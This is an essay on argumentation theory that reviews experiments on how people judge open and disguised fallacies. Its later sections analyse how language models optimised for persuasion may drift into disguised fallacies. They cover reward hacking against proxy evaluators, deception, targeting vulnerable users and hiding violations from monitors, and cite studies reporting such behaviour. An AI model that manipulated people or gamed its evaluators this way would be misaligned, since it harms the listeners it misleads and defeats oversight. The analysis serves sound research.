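Scholars of rhetoric would probably also condemn the false concession, because Anna is abusing her listeners' trust. They would be most likely to disagree with the rules about her thirty years at the bakery.

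Pragma-dialecticians and epistemologists disagree about both the rumour and the excellent figures. Anna behaves well but has a bad argument in the rumour case, and the reverse is true in the case of the figures. Siegel and Biro suggest that the two theories may not conflict, because pragma-dialectics is about how to conduct a discussion and the epistemic theory is about how to evaluate an argument. On that view, an analyst can conclude that Anna did not derail the discussion about Westbrook and still advise Ben to check whether the town ever closed its high street.

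## Do people notice derailed moves, and do such moves persuade?

Ben can object to Anna's false "we all agreed" only if he notices something wrong with it. Since 1995, van Eemeren and his colleagues have studied how ordinary people judge fallacies. They started with obvious fallacies, which people mostly rejected, and went on to disguised ones, which people judged more leniently. It is harder to establish whether fallacies persuade, because persuasion researchers have seldom set out to compare them with sound arguments.

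### Obvious fallacies

*The Extended Pragma-Dialectical Argumentation Theory Empirically Interpreted* summarises the first project, "Conceptions of Reasonableness", a set of about fifty small experiments on 24 types of fallacy. Participants read short dialogues on uncontroversial topics and rated the last contribution from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 as neutral. Each type of fallacy appeared in several dialogues so that the result wouldn't depend on a single example. The researchers also included sound replies for comparison.

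In one dialogue, A says that a Ford simply drives better, and B answers, "How would you know? You don't know the first thing about cars." In one of the sound dialogues, A claims impeccable scientific integrity, and B brings up two occasions when A tampered with research results. The second reply is at least as insulting as the first, but it is relevant because A had made his integrity the issue.

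These are the average scores for ten of the fallacies and their sound counterparts:

| Fallacy | Rule it breaks | Fallacy's score | Sound counterpart's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening physical violence | Freedom | 2.04 | 5.64 |
| Attacking the other party directly | Freedom | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Appealing to pity | Freedom | 3.86 | 5.06 |
| Answering "you too" (*tu quoque*) | Freedom | 4.45 | 5.29 |
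| Telling the doubter to prove the standpoint wrong | Burden of proof | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Appealing to what most people think | Argument scheme | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Drawing a false analogy | Argument scheme | 3.14 | 4.74 |
| Predicting a slippery slope | Argument scheme | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| Rejecting a claim because it implies something horrible | Argument scheme | 3.92 | 4.39 |
| Concluding that a claim is true because nobody has defended the opposite | Closure | 2.56 | 5.56 |

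Participants rated every type of fallacy below its sound counterpart, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one. This is good evidence that people accept the rules these fallacies break. But the project covered only four of the ten rules, and the starting point rule, which Anna broke with her false claim about Ben's concession, wasn't one of them.

Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, reports that he and his colleagues tested whether people had marked down the personal attacks for rudeness, and ruled this out. The researchers also repeated the experiments on personal attacks in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia. Participants in every country considered direct attacks the least reasonable, accusations of self-interest more reasonable, and *tu quoque* the most reasonable.

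The average rating for *tu quoque* was slightly above the midpoint, but ratings varied with the setting. Participants consistently judged the move unreasonable in scientific discussions. They were more tolerant elsewhere, perhaps because people expect some consistency between what others say and what they do. If a colleague who never checks her own figures tells Ben to check his, Ben may fairly complain of hypocrisy, but he still hasn't defended his figures.

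The remaining exception is harder to reconcile with the rules. Someone who rejects a claim because it implies something horrible is imitating *reductio ad absurdum*, a sound form of argument in which one rejects a claim because it implies something false. The scores for the two, 3.92 and 4.39, did not differ significantly. Participants seldom recognised the reductio as sound or the imitation as a fallacy.

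### Threats disguised as advice

Garssen points out that Conceptions of Reasonableness studied whether people accepted the rules, not how they recognise fallacies, so the researchers chose clear cases. A later project, "Hidden Fallaciousness", examined what happens when a speaker makes a fallacy look like its sound counterpart.

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2015), in *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated*, applied this idea to threats, which had received some of the lowest scores. They think a threat can pass for advice because both seem to use pragmatic argumentation, in which the speaker recommends an action because it will have good consequences, or advises against one because it will have bad consequences. For example, a passenger might tell a driver to slow down because he will otherwise get a speeding ticket. Someone making a threat also mentions bad consequences,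 but would cause them himself.

To disguise a threat, a speaker therefore has to present it as advice in the listener's interest and make the harm appear to come from somebody else. Van Eemeren and colleagues imagine Sally, whose neighbour John won't admit that his dog barks too much at night. She could say that she will harm the dog if he keeps denying it. Or she could conceal who would do the harm by advising him to stop the barking and adding that he surely wouldn't like "somebody" to harm his beloved pet.

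In the first experiment, 93 secondary school pupils aged 14 to 18 rated the final contribution to each of 42 three-turn dialogues. Six contained open threats, six contained disguised ones, and twelve contained sound arguments, half of them pragmatic. The other eighteen contained personal attacks of three kinds, which made the purpose of the experiment harder to guess. They also let the researchers check whether the pupils judged familiar fallacies as earlier participants had, and the scores followed the usual pattern. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 128 vocational students and a new set of dialogues.

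| Participants | Open threat | Disguised threat | Sound argument, not pragmatic | Sound pragmatic argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 pupils | 2.81 | 4.39 | 5.17 | 5.74 |
| 128 students | 2.74 | 3.76 | 5.59 | 5.58 |

Both groups rated the disguised threats as more reasonable than the open ones, by 1.58 points in the first experiment and 1.02 in the second. But neither group rated the disguised threats as highly as sound arguments. In *For your own good*, Van Eemeren, Garssen and Xie (2026) replicated the result in China, where participants were also more inclined to consider a threat reasonable if they could take it as advice.

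Because the scores are so close to the midpoint, van Eemeren and colleagues conclude that people are "clearly in doubt" about disguised threats. They may be right, but a participant who accepted half the disguised threats and firmly rejected the other half would produce the same average.

### Claims about what is true and claims about what to do

Femke Halsema used an *argumentum ad consequentiam*, or argument from consequences, when she denied that any of her party's members would have problems with recognising the Armenian genocide, on the grounds that such problems would be bad for the party. *And then you are left holding the baby!* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2019) gives another example, from a discussion between Richard Dawkins and Wendy Wright, the head of a conservative Christian organisation. Wright defended the existence of a loving creator by saying that people who believe in one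 are more likely to treat others with respect. That might be a reason to encourage the belief, but it doesn't support the claim that the creator exists.

| | Pragmatic argumentation | Argument from consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Standpoint** | We should do X | X is true |
| **Reason** | X has good consequences | X has good consequences |
| **Unstated premise** | We should do what has good consequences | Whatever has good consequences is true |

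The arguments give the same reason for different kinds of standpoint, so a speaker can disguise the fallacy by leaving it unclear which kind he or she is defending. Anna could say, "We shouldn't regard last summer's takings as disappointing, because then the council will never approve the closure." The words "shouldn't regard" could express a claim about the takings or advice on how to talk about them. Her reason is irrelevant to the claim but may support the advice.

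Van Eemeren and Garssen tested this disguise on 31 adults with 35 dialogues, five of each type. In one open fallacy, Lisa says the sun will probably never stop functioning, because otherwise life on earth would become impossible. In one disguised fallacy, Sanne and Alex are discussing whether men are more rational than women. Sanne says rationality "cannot be seen" as a male property, because seeing it that way would give men an unintended advantage when they apply for jobs or promotion.

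Participants gave the open fallacies an average rating of 2.10 and the disguised ones 3.13, so the disguise raised the rating by about a point. They still considered the disguised fallacies unreasonable. Pragmatic arguments scored 5.58, and other sound arguments 5.10.

It is less clear whether the disguise fooled anyone. According to the introduction to Sanne's dialogue, the question is whether men are more rational, so she should be defending a factual claim. But a participant could, with some justification, have taken her to be recommending how people should talk about rationality, and her argument is sound if read that way. Van Eemeren and Garssen explain that the ambiguity breaches the usage rule and may also involve changing the standpoint. The participant may have given Sanne the benefit of the doubt, as people generally do.

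Van Eemeren and Garssen describe another disguise, which they did not test here. Someone might reject evolution because it would make us descendants of apes, "and that is absurd". If "absurd" means false, the argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, but if it means horrible, the argument is a fallacy. They write that earlier participants judged the undisguised version very unreasonable, but the average of 3.92 in the first project doesn't support this. If people can't tell the plain fallacy from a *reductio*, a speaker may hardly need the disguise.

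### Insults disguised as questions about expertise

If Ben says, "I've studied retail for twenty years, and closures ruin shops," Anna can reasonably ask whether he knows anything about streets like theirs. His argument relies on his expertise, and her question is one of the critical questions for an argument from authority. If he has only said that he doubts the trial figures, the same question is a personal attack, because it implies that he has no right to doubt anything until he proves himself an expert.

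Garssen illustrates this with a Dutch dispute from 2007. The journalist Jort Kelder said on television that the lawyer Bram Moszkowicz was morally wrong to have represented both a businessman and the businessman's enemy. Moszkowicz replied that Kelder was a quizmaster and pseudo-journalist who knew nothing about such matters. Kelder had never claimed legal expertise, so Moszkowicz was answering an appeal to authority that nobody had made. Garssen thinks he got away with it, because neither the interviewer nor other commentators said that he had gone too far. Their silence is weak evidence that they missed the derailment, since they may have noticed it and chosen not to argue with him.

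Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2012), in *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated*, tested the idea in two experiments. As they expected, participants considered personal attacks less unreasonable when they looked like critical questions about an appeal to authority. The ratings were again close to the midpoint. In a later paper on threats, they wrote that this "modest degree of reasonableness" is presumably enough for speakers to get away with such moves. The experiments don't establish this, because participants didn't have to decide whether to object.

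### Were the disguised fallacies simply milder?

The disguised and open threats came from different dialogues, so they may have differed in more than their wording. In one open threat, an employee who wants a promotion reminds his employer that he knows about the employer's "creative" tax returns. In one disguised threat, a stage manager advises an actress to wear a costume she hates, saying it would be a nuisance to have to find another lead.

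Some of the pupils who gave the stage manager a higher score may have judged the situation correctly. Blackmail over tax returns is arguably worse than hinting that an actress might lose her part. The stage manager may also be entitled to decide what the cast wears, in which case he could be stating an ordinary condition of the job. Van Eemeren and colleagues themselves allow that some threats are legitimate, such as those parents make to a disobedient child at breakfast.

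As a precaution, the researchers made all the open threats indirect and non-physical. This should have made the threats seem less unreasonable, and so made the effect of the disguise harder to find. The statistical analysis also treated the dialogues as a sample of many possible ones, so one or two odd examples are unlikely to account for the result. But the analysis can't correct for open threats that were consistently nastier than the disguised ones. In the second experiment, the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

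An earlier result also suggests that the choice of dialogues can change scores by about as much as disguising the threats did in the student experiment. In Conceptions of Reasonableness, indirect threats scored 3.72, although the researchers had chosen them as clear cases. The disguised threats in the student experiment scored almost the same (3.76), while the open threats there, which were also indirect, scored about a point lower. The comparison is rough because the participants were different too.

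The consequences experiment has a similar weakness. Lisa's claim that the sun will never stop functioning is implausible in itself, whereas many participants would already have agreed with Sanne about men and women. They may have given Sanne a higher score partly because they liked her conclusion.

Sally's two ways of threatening John would make a better comparison, because the dispute and the potential harm are the same in both. If people still rated the disguised threat as more reasonable, the wording would probably be the reason.

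### Ratings and detection

Even if the two threats were perfectly matched, people's scores wouldn't show whether they had detected the disguise. The actress may understand what the stage manager means and still find his wording fairly reasonable because he was tactful. Someone else may give a disguised fallacy a low score without being able to say what is wrong with it, perhaps because the speaker sounds unpleasant.

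The rating task also directs participants' attention to whether the last reply is reasonable, and they have nothing else to do. At the meeting, Ben has to follow the discussion and think of an answer while worrying about what the shopkeepers think of him, so he may miss something he would have noticed in a questionnaire. But he knows what he said earlier and has a strong interest in correcting Anna if she misreports it.

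Researchers could test detection directly by showing two groups the same final remark after different discussions. The first group would read a discussion in which Ben says, "Fine, the trial was a success," while the second would read one in which he accepts the trial only as fair evidence. Both would then read Anna's "We all agreed that the trial was a success" and say whether they saw anything wrong with it. Good judges would object only in the second case. Without the first group, researchers couldn't distinguish good judges from people who object to everything. If they also asked both groups before and after Anna's remark whether the town should close the street, they could separately measure how much the remark persuaded people.

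### Does normatively sound argument persuade better?

In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe (2002) compared what makes messages persuasive with what argumentation theorists recommend. He summarised several of his meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. A positive correlation in the table means that the first kind of message was more persuasive than the second.

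| Comparison | Number of studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the overall conclusion, or leaving it unstated | 17 | .10 |
| Stating the conclusion in detail, or only in general terms | 18 | .10 |
| Naming the sources of information, or leaving them out | 13 | .07 |
| Spelling out the supporting argument, or leaving parts implicit | 18 | .14 |
| Answering objections, or ignoring them | 42 | .08 |
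| Mentioning objections without answering them, or ignoring them | 65 | −.05 |

These effects are small. If half of all listeners were persuadable, a correlation of .10 would mean that the better message persuaded about 55% of its audience and the other about 45%. The effects still matter because speakers often worry that being explicit will make them less persuasive. O'Keefe explains in *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect* that explicit argument is desirable because it opens a view to scrutiny, which a speaker might fear. On average, the speakers in these studies were slightly more persuasive when they were explicit.

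The meta-analyses are weaker evidence about fallacies. A speaker who leaves out a source hasn't committed a fallacy, because the burden-of-proof rule requires a defence only when somebody asks for it, so most of the comparisons are between more and less explicit versions of an acceptable message. O'Keefe adds that researchers mostly studied sources that audiences would consider good, so naming a poor source might not help. He does not claim that dubious tactics never work.

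The last row of the table can be read as a warning that openness may make a speaker less persuasive. O'Keefe sees no conflict between persuading and arguing well, because he regards mentioning an objection without answering it as avoiding the duty to defend one's standpoint. But a speaker may mention an unfavourable fact because the audience ought to know it. If Anna tells the shopkeepers about the discount vouchers and admits that she can't tell how much they contributed to the takings, she is being more open than if she keeps quiet, but she may persuade fewer people. She would do better on both counts if she had evidence that hardly anyone used the vouchers.

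O'Keefe also reviews research on how carefully people think about a message. Arguments with good evidence, important consequences and sound reasoning generally persuade better than weak ones, and their advantage grows when people pay closer attention, for example because the topic affects them personally. A speaker with poor arguments therefore has a reason to discourage scrutiny. This supports the common-sense view that fallacies work best on inattentive listeners. The support is only indirect, because the "weak" arguments in this research include arguments about trivial benefits, which needn't break any rule.

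O'Keefe's later paper *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006) gives an example in which accuracy could reduce persuasion. There is some evidence that people overestimate the dangers of smoking, and that those who see more danger are less likely to smoke. A campaigner who corrected this mistake might cause more people to smoke, while one who left it alone would be relying on a false belief to persuade people, though without saying anything false. O'Keefe asks whether campaigners have a duty to correct the mistake but doesn't settle the question. Under the ten rules, the belief could count as common ground, like the Westbrook rumour.

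### Must an argument seem reasonable to convince?

Van Eemeren and his colleagues expect reasonableness to help speakers persuade. *Effectiveness Through Reasonableness* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2012) prepared for research on this by testing three hypotheses: that people know roughly what the rules require, that they expect others to have the same standards, and that they want to hold people who break the rules accountable. If any of these were false, speakers would have less reason to argue reasonably or to appear to.

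The scores for obvious fallacies supported the first hypothesis. To test the second, the researchers asked 56 secondary school pupils to rate some replies themselves and predict how friends or relatives would rate others of the same types. The pupils gave direct personal attacks 2.90 and predicted that friends or relatives would give them 3.28. For sound replies, the figures were 4.77 and 4.94. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the pupils' own ratings and their predictions, and concluded that people expect others to judge as they do. With only 56 pupils, however, they could easily have missed a modest difference. People may also well expect less fairness from an opponent than from the friends and relatives the pupils were asked about.

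For the third hypothesis, 59 pupils rated how far each reply violated a norm, on a scale from 1 (an absolute violation) to 7 (no violation). Direct attacks scored 2.97 and sound replies 4.76. The ratings show that the pupils thought a personal attack broke a norm, but don't show whether they wanted anyone to hold the speaker accountable.

Van Eemeren and colleagues infer that we can in principle expect reasonable arguments to persuade, although other factors may matter more. They also say, more strongly, that arguers won't persuade anyone if their contributions are unreasonable, but this doesn't follow from the results because none of the three tests measured persuasion. The findings would fit the opposite prediction just as well, because a speaker who knows that listeners dislike fallacies has a reason to disguise them instead of giving them up.

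The claim is easier to defend in the narrower sense that van Eemeren and Grootendorst gave to "convincing", which covers only persuasion through rational consideration. A fallacy then can't convince, almost by definition. Van Eemeren and colleagues plan to restrict their research on effectiveness to effects that speakers achieve by reasonable means. That would leave out someone who sends money to Mr Chris because of a divine revelation, even though his behaviour has changed.

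### Insinuation, trust and agreement

De Oliveira Fernandes and Oswald (2024), in *Insinuated vs Asserted Ad Hominem*, came closer to measuring how a disguised fallacy affects an audience. In the Amsterdam dialogues, speakers who made a personal attack often also disagreed in a hostile way. To avoid this, the two researchers wrote 39 dialogues in which the second speaker always began with "I think you are wrong". The speaker then stated a personal attack outright, insinuated the same attack, or gave a neutral argument. Each of the 50 participants saw all three kinds of reply, but only one version of any dialogue.

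Participants rated the speaker's ability, benevolence and integrity from 0 to 10.

| Speaker's reply | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attack | 3.35 | 2.47 | 3.20 |
| Insinuated attack | 3.73 | 3.06 | 3.78 |
| Neutral argument | 6.17 | 5.52 | 6.05 |

Insinuating the attack helped the speaker a little. Because the attack itself stayed the same, this difference is easier to attribute to the wording than the differences in the experiments on threats. But audiences trusted speakers who made no attack even more, rating them over two points higher than those who insinuated one.

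This was the last of four experiments, and the earlier three had mixed results on persuasion. In the first, participants thought that stated and insinuated attacks supported the speaker's disagreement equally well. In the second, participants considered the insinuated attacks more persuasive, but the researchers had not defined "persuasive" and suspect that some participants were judging whether the reply was adequate. In the third, insinuation made no difference to whether participants agreed with either speaker. De Oliveira Fernandes and Oswald conclude that insinuation mainly protects the speaker's image.

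The third experiment is the most relevant to persuasive effect because it measured agreement, which is closer to belief change than a rating of reasonableness is. Its result does not support the idea that disguising an attack persuades people. But it is only one experiment on one kind of fallacy, and it compared two versions of an attack rather than comparing an attack with a sound criticism of the same person.

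The participants in all these experiments were also bystanders. Macagno (2013), in *Strategies of Character Attack*, distinguishes several things a personal attack can do, including ending the dialogue, pressing an opponent to withdraw a standpoint and turning an audience against the opponent. Only the last depends on what bystanders think. To find out whether an attack would silence Ben, researchers would have to put participants in his position and see whether they raised the objection again.

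## Why might a system trained to persuade drift into derailed moves?

A person who disguises a threat as advice has usually thought about how to word it. A computer program could come to make the same move without any plan, if its developers kept reinforcing whatever changed people's minds. They could do this through reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. The argument that such a program would drift into derailed moves has three premises and a conclusion:

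1. Developers reward the program for its persuasive effect.
2. Some derailed moves have more persuasive effect than the sound moves that could replace them.
3. Derailed moves that somebody notices earn less.
4. Training therefore makes unnoticed derailed moves more common.

Researchers have already built systems that are rewarded for changing a listener's position. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained one language model to persuade another. The reward, called persuasion gain, was how much more the listener's final choice favoured the target position than its starting beliefs would have. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used a similar reward in simulated criminal trials. One model argues for conviction, and another plays a juror who reports a probability of conviction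 after each turn. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is the juror's final probability minus the initial one. If the juror moves from 0.1 to 0.9, the arguing model receives a reward of 0.8, whether it took its evidence from the case file or invented it.

A reward for convincing jurors needs no separate penalty for fabrication, because a juror who sees through a fabrication will presumably be less convinced. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser expected human arguers to stretch acceptable moves because they don't want to look unreasonable. A program without that wish could end up doing the same because listeners reject its obvious fabrications and accept its exaggerations.

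### When a derailed move pays

A small model makes the argument more exact. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a sound move earns s. A derailed move earns g if nobody notices the breach and costs c if somebody does, which happens with probability p. On average the derailed move earns (1 − p)g − pc, so it beats the sound one when

p < (g − s) / (g + c).

Let s be 4, g be 7 and c be 5. The threshold is then 3/12, or 0.25. A chatbot arguing for the street closure could falsely tell Ben that he had already agreed to it, which he would notice four times out of five. Or it could exaggerate a concession he really made, as Anna did, which he might notice one time in five. The table shows the average reward for each move, and what happens if the developers raise c, the penalty for a noticed breach, to 13.

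| Move | Chance that Ben notices | Average reward, c = 5 | Average reward, c = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | – | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Blatant | 0.8 | −2.6 | −9.0 |
| Disguised | 0.2 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Better disguised | 0.1 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

With the lower penalty, training would remove the blatant move and keep the disguised one. The higher penalty lowers the threshold to 3/20, or 0.15, so the disguised move is no longer worthwhile, but the better disguised one still is. As long as g exceeds s, no finite penalty brings the threshold to zero. A developer who raised the penalty and then saw fewer violations couldn't tell from the count alone whether the program was arguing better or hiding its violations better.

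Heavy penalties can also backfire if the evaluator sometimes mistakes a sound move for a fallacy. If the penalty c is 13 and the evaluator makes this mistake one time in ten, the sound move's average reward is only 2.3, and the disguised move, at 3.0, again has the higher reward.

If g doesn't exceed s, the threshold is zero or negative, and the program gains nothing by breaking a rule, however well it hides the breach. Disguising a move can lower g toward s, since a threat that sounds like advice may frighten people less. If the disguised move gained only 5, the threshold would be 0.1 even with the lower penalty, so Ben's one-in-five chance of noticing would deter the program.

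### Do derailed moves gain more?

The argument's weakest premise is that some derailed moves persuade better than sound ones. Experiments on human audiences have not settled whether this is true, and any gap may well be small. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story. For a typical choice, the average difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of a message corresponded to a correlation of only about .10.

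The version that did better on average didn't do so reliably. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated prediction intervals, the ranges in which the result of the next similar study would probably fall, and these included results in both directions, even after accounting for several conditions that might explain the variation. Choosing to tell a story needn't break any rule, so the review doesn't measure the gap between g and s directly. But if fallacies and sound arguments differ in effect as little as these messages do, even a mildly attentive audience could remove the incentive to derail. In the model, when a derailed move is worth 4.2 and a sound move 4, the detection threshold is about 0.02, so the sound move would do better if listeners noticed one breach in forty.

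However, averages may be a poor guide to what training will do. A campaigner choosing one version of a leaflet needs to know which works better overall, but a program can use a different move in each conversation, and its training reinforces the moves that worked in each. If a false "we all agreed" persuades tired listeners and annoys alert ones, the program could persuade more people by using it only on the tired ones. To do that, it would have to tell the two groups apart, and O'Keefe and Hoeken's results suggest that it is difficult to predict which moves will work in which situations.

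The strength of the program's case probably matters more. Anna has real figures, so she can do fairly well by arguing soundly. Someone who has to defend a bad standpoint may get almost nothing from sound argument. If s were 1 instead of 4, the threshold in the original example would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and much clumsier fallacies would be worth using. A program that must argue for whatever its operator assigns will sometimes be in this position. The one in Wei and colleagues' trials, for example, has to seek a conviction however weak the evidence is. The premise is therefore plausible for some listeners and some standpoints, and the argument needs only that. Drift is most likely where the program has little to say for its side.

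### Optimising a stand-in

Developers who want good arguments but reward persuasive ones are using persuasiveness as a proxy for quality, which is harder to measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high proxy scores correlate with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then produces kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, and superficial features come to dominate the score.

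*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example with three answers to a question. Each answer's score is 60% true quality and 40% superficial appeal.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Superficial appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

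A developer who tested the score on ordinary output would mostly see A and B, and would find that the better answer scores higher. But C, the worst answer, scores highest of all. Suppose the developer now has the model produce several answers each time and keeps the one with the highest score. With these numbers, the average results are:

| Answers produced each time | Average score of the one kept | Average quality of the one kept |
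|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little selection improves quality because it mostly replaces weaker arguments with better ones. Heavy selection keeps turning up a third kind of output. In a persuasive program, this could be a disguised fallacy that the untrained model produced so rarely that nobody thought to check how the evaluator would score it.

Real language models show the same rise and fall. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising a model against a proxy reward at first raised the true reward, roughly in proportion to the square root of the model's distance from the original model. Beyond a certain distance, the true reward stalled or fell (recounted in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*).

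Aouad and colleagues studied how this limit depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. They used a large model's judgements in place of human preferences, and trained smaller models to imitate them from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of two answers. The best achievable improvement grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by about 40% between 600 and 300,000. If the same law held for an evaluator that learned to recognise fallacies from examples, adding examples would help slowly, and developers would have to limit how hard they optimised against it. The law may not carry over, since the experiments didn't concern persuasion and treated a large model's judgements as the true ones.

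A proxy can also rise without any effect on quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose reward depended on surface features of its answers. As the model learned to produce those features, that reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a proxy as the true goal plus an error. Optimising the proxy tends to remain useful if extreme values are more common in the goal, and can become harmful if they are more common in the error. The harm from training a system to persuade therefore depends partly on whether the most persuasive moves possible are excellent arguments or highly effective tricks. Nobody has measured this, and the answer could differ between a seminar and a sales call.

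Whether persuasion is a proxy depends on what the person rewarding it wants. If a seller wants only sales and rewards the system for them, a fallacy that sells the product serves his goal. The reward doesn't match what the buyer needs, but the seller may have no reason to correct that.

### Persuading without a falsehood

Pressure to persuade can also favour moves that contain no falsehood and break no rule. A health campaigner can tell people that taking their blood pressure medicine will probably let them play with their grandchildren, or that they might lose that chance if they don't take it. O'Keefe points out in *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* that people don't know they might have chosen differently if they had heard the other version. A program trained to persuade would settle on one version even if it were only slightly, but reliably, more effective.

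Choosing which evidence to produce can have a much larger effect. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to decide correctly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the evidence raises the probability of guilt to at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

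Without any evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three out of seven innocent defendants. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
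|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants in the first column are guilty, so the judge puts the probability of guilt at 50% and convicts them all. If the prosecutor's evidence also implicated one more innocent defendant, the probability would drop to 30 out of 61 and the judge would acquit the whole group. When the evidence points to innocence, the judge is certain the defendant is innocent. Her average estimate of the probability of guilt across all the cases is still 30%, as Bayes's rule for updating probabilities requires, but the prosecutor has arranged the evidence so that 60% of cases end in conviction.

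The judge decides correctly in 70 of the 100 cases, since she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones. She would have done equally well by ignoring the evidence and acquitting everyone. The investigation benefited only the prosecutor, although every report was true.

Unlike a deceived audience, the judge also knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Ben couldn't allow for the missing vouchers because he didn't know that Anna had left them out. If the judge wrongly believed that the investigation always revealed the truth, the prosecutor could use a test that pointed to guilt every time, and she would convict all 100 defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game, including those in which the sender may say anything. A lie can therefore beat the designed investigation only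 if the judge misunderstands what the prosecutor is doing.

Cheng and You based their training on this theory and describe the result as influence through selective disclosure, without deception. But the prosecutor is honest because the law makes him report every outcome. Cheng and You's reward depends only on the listener's final choice, so it doesn't require the program to do the same.

### What could prevent the drift

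If sound argument is the most effective kind, training for persuasion will favour it. This is most likely with attentive listeners. O'Keefe reported in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* that they respond more to the quality of an argument, and they are probably also more likely to notice a breach. A program trained on such an audience could become more reasonable without anyone intending it.

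Repeated dealings can also discourage deceit. If Ben catches the chatbot misreporting his concession, he may ignore it next time. Suppose the chatbot loses two more conversations with him this way, and a sound move would have earned it 4 in each. This adds 8 to the loss from a noticed breach, which raises c from 5 to 13 and rules out the disguised move in the earlier table. *Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms* (2023) models a stricter version, in which a platform keeps a record of each seller. A seller who manipulates a buyer into buying a poor product permanently loses its good reputation if the platform learns that the buyer was dissatisfied.

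This works best when people eventually find out what they bought. Ben may never learn whether the closure helped trade, since he can't see what would have happened without it. Reputation may also not produce full candour. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) studies a patient speaker who addresses one listener after another and may have scruples about lying. Under certain conditions, the most this speaker can gain approaches what he would get in a single round of Bayesian persuasion, which would put him in the prosecutor's position. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) also cites a result that concern for long-run reputation generally can't fully replace a binding commitment.

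A more practical difficulty is that reputation affects training only if later conversations affect the reward. In Wei and colleagues' trials, each game ends after three turns, and no juror remembers the program's conduct in an earlier case. A company might lose customers over a program's deceptions for months without the loss affecting the reward used to train the program.

Developers can instead reward accuracy. If the prosecutor's pay depended on correct verdicts, he would choose the investigation that always revealed the truth, and the judge would decide all 100 cases correctly. Wei and colleagues also found that combining penalties for misconduct with guidance on acceptable strategies gave the best balance they achieved between persuasiveness and good conduct. Accuracy is easiest to reward when the evaluator can compare the program's claims with a fixed file of evidence.

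The discussion rules require more than accuracy. A fact-checker would pass Anna's account of the ten Saturdays even though it left out the vouchers, and would also pass a personal attack on Ben if it were true. To penalise the attack, developers need an evaluator that can distinguish it from relevant criticism of Ben. Further training will then favour whatever attacks the evaluator misses.

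## What happens to arguments when language models are optimised for persuasion?

Researchers have tested the persuasiveness of language models on tens of thousands of people, and have trained models to sell products and win votes. In several of these experiments, more persuasive models also made more false claims. That doesn't yet confirm the drift argument's prediction of more derailed moves, because a speaker can make a false claim without breaking a discussion rule, and can derail a discussion without saying anything false.

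Suppose a council trains a chatbot to win support for closing the high street. Afterwards, the chatbot might mislead Ben in any of these ways:

| What the chatbot writes | What is wrong with it | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| "Takings rose on all ten Saturdays." | It is false, because they rose on eight. | Anyone with the figures |
| "You've already agreed that the trial was a success." | It breaks the starting point rule. | Anyone who has read the whole conversation |
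| "Takings rose on eight of the ten Saturdays." | It is true but leaves out the discount vouchers. | Only someone who knows about the vouchers |

Training could make one of these more common and another less common. If a developer penalised false figures, the chatbot might always report the takings correctly but regularly exaggerate what Ben has conceded.

### Training on an audience's approval

Some of the early evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on the approval of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An average over all the conversations would hide most of this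 manipulation. Using another model to filter out bad conversations during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

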